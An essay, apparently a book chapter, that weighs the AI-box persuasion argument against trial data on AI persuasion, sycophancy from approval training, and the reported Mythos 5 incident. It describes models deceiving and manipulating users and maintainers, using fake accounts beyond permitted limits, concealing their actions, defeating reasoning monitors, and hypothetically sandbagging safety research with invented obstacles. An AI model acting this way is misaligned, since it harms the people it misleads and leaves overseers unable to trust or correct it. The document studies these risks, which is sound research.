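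Published accounts of the containment failures that led to these measures describe models exploiting technical weaknesses. None reports a model persuading a staff member to help it.

Once a model has passed a safety review, OpenAI's employees use it in their ordinary work, outside the research sandbox, before it is released to the public.

| System | Who reads its answers | What else it can reach |
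|---|---|---|
| Boxed oracle of the early essays | A few gatekeepers | Nothing |
| Public assistants | More than a billion people | The web, and whatever users connect |
| OpenAI model at the research stage | Research staff and monitoring systems | A stored copy of the web and tools inside the sandbox |
| OpenAI model in internal use | Employees | The internet, internal messages, source code and infrastructure |

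According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI calls the move to internal use a major change in risk and monitors everything its frontier models produce there. By default, employees who use its coding tool must also let an automatic reviewer judge risky operations and send them back for a decision. The reviewer, which does not feel loneliness or pity, takes over part of the gatekeeper's job.

Some people in the industry would now keep the strongest models inside their companies permanently. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models, and whether to train new ones at all. One proposal is to keep the models internal and sell products based on them in fields such as science and mathematics. This is closer to the oracle of the early essays than anything else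 since 2022, with a company's own staff as the questioners and mathematics as the most suitable subject, as it was for those oracles.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the argument about steering supports this. An internal model has far fewer readers than a public one, but they include the people who build its successors. If an engineer asks it which of three equally workable datasets to train the next model on, it could recommend the one most likely to pass on its own tendencies, as the oracle in the vaccine example steered the ministry.

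Keeping a model internal protects the public from people who would misuse it and from whatever the model might have told them, but it also leaves the company to do nearly all the checking. Anyone with a modest budget can ask a public assistant the same question 40,000 times, while an outside researcher needs Anthropic's permission to ask Model 2 at all.

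## How far text moves people: persuasion measured in trials

An assistant that swayed one voter in 200 could decide a close election, whereas a boxed AI would need to persuade only one gatekeeper. Randomised trials provide the comparison group that the AI-box games lacked. Researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive AI, a human persuader or a chatbot that discusses something harmless, then compare how much each group's views change. The results bear on two of the six premises, those about persuasive power and insight into people.

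### Paid persuaders, canvassers and debating champions

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AIs were on average about as persuasive as humans. But many of the humans in early comparisons had little reason to try hard.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for talking them into an assigned answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Of 888 quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. Those working alone got 70% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the score rose to 78% with a human and 82% with Claude. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, it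 fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude. Claude therefore lowered the score by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers. The quiz recorded people's immediate answers, so it doesn't show how long they went on believing them.

The human persuaders in the quiz were amateurs and typed about 14 words per question, while Claude typed about 70. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited professionals for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

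| Persuader | Average shift beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| Leading AI models | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching produced no statistically detectable improvement in their results. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

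When the researchers followed up with the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. This fading matters less for a gatekeeper, who may need only a minute to open the box, than for a government that takes a year to pass a law. It also supports requiring a delay before any release, although the follow-up came too late to show whether one night would be enough.

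### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

In 2025, Hackenburg's group studied what makes AI models persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than the other strategies they tried. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. The same methods also made the models less accurate.

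The 2026 trial tested this explanation by making the AI's replies shorter and slower. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

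Builders of a box could easily impose the same limit of 50 words a reply, which would cut the AI's effect by about a third. But their gatekeeper would still face an AI as persuasive as a coached debating champion. To make it less persuasive than that, they would have to restrict its answers much more tightly.

Readers were also bad at detecting false claims. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

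In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The study had no control group because people in earlier trials of this kind had hardly changed their beliefs after an unrelated chat. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

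| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage on average, although arguments against a theory more often produced very large changes of mind. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points when told to raise it. This result reflects how OpenAI had trained the model and is weak evidence of how persuasive it could have been.

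The third row matters most for the old argument. Telling the model to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the effect, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing the other side. But the model still slightly increased people's belief in false theories by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the oracle in the reactor example steered a government without telling a provable lie.

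In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below where it had started. The researchers had to correct everyone straight away, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. A boxed AI's reader would benefit from a correction only if someone else knew it was needed.

### Books and economic policy

All these conversations were open attempts to change someone's mind. An oracle that steers its questioners would more likely do it while helping them with something else, and two trials resemble that situation.

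Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book. They secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. An ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top raised this only to 22%, and a chatbot that listed them first in neutral language raised it to 27%. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61% of shoppers chose one. When it was also instructed to hide the promotion, 41% did, and only about one shopper in seven noticed any bias.

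This experiment is a small-scale version of the health ministry's vaccine decision. The sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and the shoppers had come for advice. In the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, the share of shoppers who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by only about five percentage points after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

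In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found much less movement in political views. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

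Shoppers who wanted a recommendation were therefore far easier to steer than people who already held a view and had come mostly to talk about something else. That fits the claim that influencing a choice among acceptable options takes much less persuasion than overcoming a refusal. People in the two trials also received different amounts of persuasion, since every shopper had to discuss books, while a user in the other trial might seldom mention the policy.

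Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. This is a good argument about ordinary users. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than the trials suggest. Tadepalli sees no evidence of mass AI persuasion outside the trials.

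Even one point could do harm, however. If half the public disagrees with an assistant and it wins over one in 100 of them, it has moved one person in 200 overall, which is the shift that decided the imaginary election among 20 million voters. It is less clear whether the effect is real, because with about 1,050 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier views. An effect too small to detect in a trial of 3,160 people could still matter in an electorate of millions, and election results alone would not reveal it.

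### A persuader that asks few questions

The trials give surprisingly little sign that an AI needs to understand the people it is trying to persuade, as Vinge's prisoner understood its captors, or to study them beforehand, as Tuxedage studied his opponents.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game to isolate this skill. A target must choose one of three policy proposals and knows only some of their effects. The persuader wants the target to choose, say, proposal A. The target will choose A if it learns two particular facts, but B if it learns everything. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and values, then reveal some facts and withhold others.

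In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 model won 65% of its games when the screen displayed the target's knowledge and values, but 6% when it had to discover them by asking, no better than revealing facts at random. Human persuaders won 22% and 29%, respectively. They asked more questions than o3 and then revealed about half as many facts.

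The result changed when the targets were people choosing by their own preferences. Without being shown what the targets thought, o3 won 43% of its games and the human persuaders won 37%, a difference that chance could easily explain. o3 asked fewer than one question per game and stated about five facts. Across all its games in this experiment, it persuaded 66% of the people, although only 12% of the same conversations would have persuaded the program. People volunteer what they care about, and a persuasive case can change what they value.

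o3's failure in the first experiment may reflect poor planning over several steps as much as a poor grasp of minds. The model dates from April 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Its success with people is more revealing, because it came without the skill the game was built to measure. Information about the target did seem to help. o3's success rate rose to 94% when the screen displayed the person's survey answers, but that figure is based on only 18 games, and the size of the gain depends on which games the analysis excludes.

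Personalisation has added little in other trials. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg's group, tailoring arguments to personal data mattered less than the AI's training or instructions. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), an AI talked with Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Across two experiments with 1,802 people, arguments tailored to a person's values reduced belief no more than arguments tailored to the information they needed. Both versions answered each person's specific claim, which an AI can do from the conversation alone.

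For the second premise, general knowledge of people and the subject seems to be enough to move the average reader. But a gatekeeper is one person, who may respond very differently from the average. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from the AI. In 44 of the 84 conversations they sorted by pattern, people barely changed their opinions. In the other 40, people's opinions shifted a long way early on and then drifted part of the way back. An AI with a million questioners can ignore the people who barely change their minds, but an AI with a single gatekeeper can't, and it might need to know that gatekeeper well to have any chance.

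### What a gatekeeper knows, has promised and could lose

Unlike the people in these trials, a gatekeeper has resolved not to release the AI, knows that it wants to get out, and could lose a great deal. The gatekeeper must also act rather than just state an opinion, and may talk with the AI for years.

Knowing that the other party is a machine seems not to protect people from persuasion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that messages about public policy moved Americans’ views by almost 10 points, whether they were labeled as written by an AI or a human expert. Knowing may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking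 to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. A gatekeeper who thinks it is pointless to argue with a machine may likewise leave its claims unanswered.

Knowing that the machine is trying to persuade you is more useful. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial on 60 British policy issues, disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its estimated effect by at least two points on every issue, while a simple label did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a modest amount of teaching also gave some protection. But in the bookshop trial, a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label lowered the share of sponsored choices only from 61% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. A warning gives people a reason to defend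 an opinion, but shoppers who don't have one may reasonably take the suggestion anyway.

Researchers have often tested persuasion on people with firm opinions, but a firm opinion is not the same as a commitment to refuse. In the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. In the trial by Hopkins and colleagues, the strongest believers in election fraud moved furthest, although they also had the most room to move. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported that six-minute chats before the 2024 American election moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, including among strong partisans. None of these people had promised beforehand to hold out, or had an employer relying on them to do so.

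*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a trial in which personalised conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days but did not make them more confident. Doubt may lead a voter to switch sides, but an unsure gatekeeper can still leave the box shut, because that requires no confidence that the AI is dangerous.

It is hard to predict how much an AI will change people's actions from how much it changes their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones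 that won the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did.

If the same holds for opening a box, a determined gatekeeper is safer than a sympathetic one. Lemoine, who already believed that LaMDA was a person, was closer to the petition's supporters than to its opponents. Costello and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and action. Their models persuaded people that conspiracy theories were more likely to be true, but left them hardly more willing to post in support of those theories.

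The stakes in all these trials were small. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The petition trial used bonuses of up to £4, which is still less than the ten dollars in Yudkowsky's first box game. The trials therefore cannot settle Shulman's claim that Yudkowsky could not win against anyone with a serious reason to refuse.

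Repeated contact may help either the persuader or the person being persuaded. In the quiz, Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank from about 13 points at the start to about four by the tenth question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards, 61% of the time instead of 73%. The human persuaders saw no such drop. This is reassuring where people catch an AI misleading them, but an oracle that answered honestly until the decisive question would avoid the drop.

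The eight-week trial tested quiet argument over a long period but open argument in only one conversation. A gatekeeper could face open argument every day. Velez and colleagues' reason for discounting the larger figure also does not apply to a gatekeeper, whose job is to talk to the AI.

| The gatekeeper's situation | Closest test so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Forewarned | Labels and disclosures of persuasive intent | Warning plus training against a persistent AI |
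| Committed to refusing | Strong prior opinions | A promise to refuse, made in advance |
| Much to lose | Bonuses of a few pounds | Serious loss of money, work or safety |
| Must act | Petitions, donations and book choices | An act the person has resolved not to take |
| Talks with the AI for a long time | Ten quiz questions; eight weeks of quiet argument | Weeks of open argument on one question |

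No published controlled trial appears to combine these conditions or to reproduce the gatekeeper's choice, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could promise each participant $100 for keeping an imaginary box shut through a two-hour conversation, forfeited if they release the AI, and have them explain in advance why they will refuse. Half would talk with a model trying to get out and half with one that discussed something else. The second group would show how often people release the AI out of boredom or curiosity.

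Such a trial would need many gatekeepers. Even if 300 of them faced the persuasive model and none gave in, the true release rate could still be as high as 1% per conversation, which is far too high for a long confinement.

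## Training on approval: motive and checking in today's assistants

In most of the persuasion trials, the model argued for a position because researchers had told it to. An assistant would need another reason to manipulate its users without being told to. Developers may accidentally supply one by training assistants partly on whether people like their answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned of this in 2012, before anyone had such a system to examine. Researchers can now measure how often training on approval produces manipulation, and whether anyone notices it before acting on the answer.

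### From ratings to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals rate responses on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and on whether users like them.

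In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people cannot rate every practice answer, so developers collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three scores. The first measures what the developers want, such as a correct answer, the second is the rating a person gives, often in a hurry, and the third is the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training raises the third score, and it raises the first only as far as the two agree.

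Raters usually compare two answers, A and B, and a standard formula converts their choices into scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct the user. If raters prefer the agreeable reply 60% of the time, its score must exceed the correction's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving far from the original model. With this penalty, the optimal model's odds of agreeing are 1.5^(1/β) times the original model's. The table shows the result for a model that agreed 10% of the time before training.

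| Weight of the penalty, β | Replies that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% |

Raters with only a slight preference for agreement can produce a model that agrees almost every time. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy is usually called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward, which makes the model agree more than it did before, and proposes a change to the training that prevents the increase.

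Hasty raters can also train a model to make its false answers more plausible. Suppose they approve 90% of true answers, 60% of plausible false ones and 10% of obviously false ones. A model that can find the true answer still does best by giving it. If it can't, it does best by giving a plausible false answer, unless raters approve of admitting ignorance more than 60% of the time. As with the program that chose a false drug leaflet, this can happen without anyone giving the model a wish to deceive.

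The first studies of sycophancy in language models, by Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022 and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in 2023, showed that the models tended to confirm their users' beliefs and found some evidence that RLHF contributed to this. But in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) considered it unclear how much of the tendency comes from pretraining.

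### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of any one change. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also said there that 500 million people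 were using ChatGPT each week.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

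Approval therefore affected the outcome twice, first when the thumbs signal helped shape the model and again when OpenAI used people's reactions to decide whether to release it. The second step resembles the imaginary company that tries ten versions of a tool and sells the one customers come back to. OpenAI would still have taken that step if it had left the thumbs signal out of training. Having more users try the update for a few days would not have corrected the mistake either, because users liked the update and the test measured whether they liked it.

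### Targeting two users in a hundred

Five months before the update, Williams and colleagues had trained models on a simulated version of the same signal. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. After each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate replies that got a thumbs-up and avoid those that got a thumbs-down. The conversations had 128,000 starting points across four settings.

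| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A pleasant first experience | To leave out the bad consequences |
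| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost all of these situations. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. In the main version, the descriptions included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

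Here the second premise, insight into people, arises as a by-product of the reward. It also makes the manipulation hard to find. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would find two susceptible users on average, with a 13% chance of finding none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity do not include such users, and the model trained on a user pool that was 2% susceptible scored no worse on these tests than the original model.

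Two safeguards worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. The second safeguard was another AI that removed conversations it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That question contains no false statement for a checker to find, much like the answers of the oracle that steered a government towards one safe reactor.

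No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their settings are unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that some do. The same behaviour appeared in other small models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But paid raters are harder to exploit than users. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge a particular answer, so it can learn what works on raters in general but cannot target the gullible ones.

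### What the raters and the model could not see

Wen and colleagues paid people to judge a model's work on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The first task had 35 raters experienced in reading and question-answering, and the second had 10 students experienced in programming. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. They judged work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

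| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests as the reward | 14.3 | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more accurate. On the story questions, the model learned to defend wrong choices with consistent arguments and invented or selectively quoted evidence that people found convincing. On the programming task, its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

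Later researchers found serious faults in this experiment. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the stories to 482 tokens (words or fragments of words), about a tenth of their average length. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the model no longer had enough text to work out the answer. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. Many of the programming problems were also cut short.

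Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who wrote the critique, restored the full stories for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the study with human judges. Carroll had also co-led the experiment on simulated users, and he and his co-authors still think optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

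Wen and colleagues replied that they left out information by design, since real raters do not have time to read long articles either. That is true of many raters, but it does not explain why the model should also be missing the story. Their figures therefore show that a model learns to sound convincing when it cannot find the truth and its scorer cannot check it. They do not support the broader claim that ordinary RLHF makes a model deceptive. Whether the fourth route to a motive is open thus depends partly on whether the scorer can check the model's answers. In a supplementary experiment by Wen and colleagues, models trained on real correctness misled people far less often.

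### A learned habit and a plan

These experiments and the GPT-4o episode support the claim that training can select answers for their effect on people, but not the further claim that a model pursues a plan across conversations. An assistant may praise a business idea because praise has earned high ratings. It would be following a plan if it praised the idea on Monday so that the user would accept its investment advice on Friday.

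The best sign that a model is planning would be an unwelcome reply that lowers its current rating but raises its later ratings or influence. A model that had only learned to please people would always favour the reply they like now. A researcher could look for such unwelcome replies in an assistant that remembers its users by comparing its early replies with those of a copy that expects no further contact.

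Williams and colleagues looked for something similar when they trained models over up to ten steps of conversation. They found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but the longer training was unstable, so this may reflect a weak method rather than a natural limit. Models in their therapy setting did write private reasoning that showed a willingness to manipulate users, usually for the users' supposed benefit. But each of those conversations lasted only one exchange, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its reply.

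A model can push many people in the same direction without planning to, because all its copies share the same habits. The effect on the public may be much the same as if it had planned to. The difference matters to people trying to stop it, because they can detect a habit by repeating a question many times, whereas a model with a plan might behave well until it mattered.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

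In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 did try to influence people over many steps in order to finish a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked it to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against hacking. The model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake accounts to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

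AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of these, out of the 43 runs it took part in. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but the behaviour also occurred when the model had everything it needed.

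The maintainer was not rating the model, so a wish for that person's approval does not explain the fake accounts. AISI concluded that the model was trying to complete its task and that deception emerged as a by-product. Bostrom had a similar fear about powerful search processes. An earlier search had produced an oscillator that worked by picking up signals from nearby computers. In the case AISI studied, the useful resource nearby was a person who could approve code. An ordinary assignment can therefore give a model a motive to manipulate people, even if the model has no lasting aim.

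One agent also left public messages that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. *Thinking Inside the Box* had suggested that an oracle might leave information for its later self. These messages are the closest thing in the incident to a plan across conversations, but all the agents were working on the same task within a few days, so the messages are not evidence of an aim that would have outlasted the task.

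Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

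Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. Asking a model about its intentions is therefore a poor check on what it will do. Reading the models' reasoning was also an unreliable check. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacks included explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated and gave bad reasons. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue.

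Williams and colleagues had found the same pattern in their small models, which misread a user's situation to justify whatever training had rewarded. Both groups call this motivated reasoning. It makes monitoring harder because a monitor that reads the reasoning finds an apparently innocent explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than in answers to direct questions, but they could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

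The maintainer's position was like a gatekeeper's, since one person could let the code in and an AI was trying to persuade that person to do it. The maintainer did not let it in, and had not agreed to take part in a game. But the maintainer had not been asked to guard against an AI either, and AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

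### Proofs that a program can check

The maintainer could at least inspect the code before accepting it. Mathematics offers a much better check, as the early writers on oracles hoped. A proof checker such as Lean takes a proof written in a formal language and uses a simple program to test whether every step follows from earlier ones, so charm, length and false confidence don't affect the result.

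AI systems can already write proofs in this form. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and wrote its proofs in Lean. People had first translated the problems into Lean.

People who read such a proof must still confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this usually involves checking about a page of definitions instead of hundreds of pages of argument. If developers also use the checker's verdict as the reward in training, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof, the model gets no reward for impressing people. Proof checking can thus weaken two premises, by catching false answers and by removing the reason to produce persuasive ones.

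Most questions people ask assistants have no such checker. A user who asks whether to leave a job or a partner never learns how the other choice would have turned out. A good outcome would be weak evidence that the advice was good, and the user will have given the answer a thumbs-up long before the outcome is known.

### Research that falls short without saying so

Research lies between these extremes, since people can test a finished result but cannot easily tell whether a failed attempt was honest. In an invented example, a laboratory uses a model to write code, and the model quietly makes less effort when the code is for safety research. It abandons promising solutions and reports obstacles that do not exist. It completes 15% of hard safety tasks, compared with 20% of equally hard tasks of other kinds.

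The model fails at least four times in five on both kinds of work, so no single failure would look suspicious. The laboratory would need about 900 independent tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

An open refusal would do less damage, because the researchers would know they needed another way to do the work. An invented obstacle might instead persuade them that the idea itself was bad. The assistant would then have used an unchecked answer to steer people whose research affects how later models turn out.

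Such a gap would also be better evidence than flattery that the model has a preference about the outside world, because hidden failure does not obviously please anyone. It still would not require a plan, because if training had given every copy of the model the same reluctance, the gap would appear without any copy thinking about the next task.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues at AISI looked for sabotage of this kind in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had four leading models work as coding assistants inside an imaginary AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two Claude models frequently refused to take part, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. The result is reassuring about blatant sabotage, but a search for confirmed cases could miss a loss of effort as small as the one in the example.

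### How well the countermeasures have worked

There is a good case that ordinary assistants have little reason to scheme. Most training on human ratings scores one exchange at a time, so a reply meant to influence a later conversation earns no extra reward. But this also encourages flattery, because users rate the reply before they find out whether the advice was any good. A company could try to correct this by rewarding the model for the user's satisfaction a month later, but then managing the user's mood and expectations over that month would raise its score. Developers now also train models on long tasks, in which one reward can depend on hundreds of steps.

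After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block a release over a model's behaviour even when users liked it. Measurements across the industry, however, show no clear improvement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it examined offered more considerations supporting the user than opposing them, and that all of them, on average, agreed with users and flattered them. Scores had risen slightly since 2024, but chance could explain the increase.

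The same work gives some reason not to overrate the harm. Its researchers also built chatbots more sycophantic than any model on the market, and even these did not polarise participants' choices. Flattery is a flaw in the product, but it isn't steering if it leaves the user's decision unchanged. If the slight rise in sycophancy is real and continues at its current rate, ordinary models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as those chatbots.

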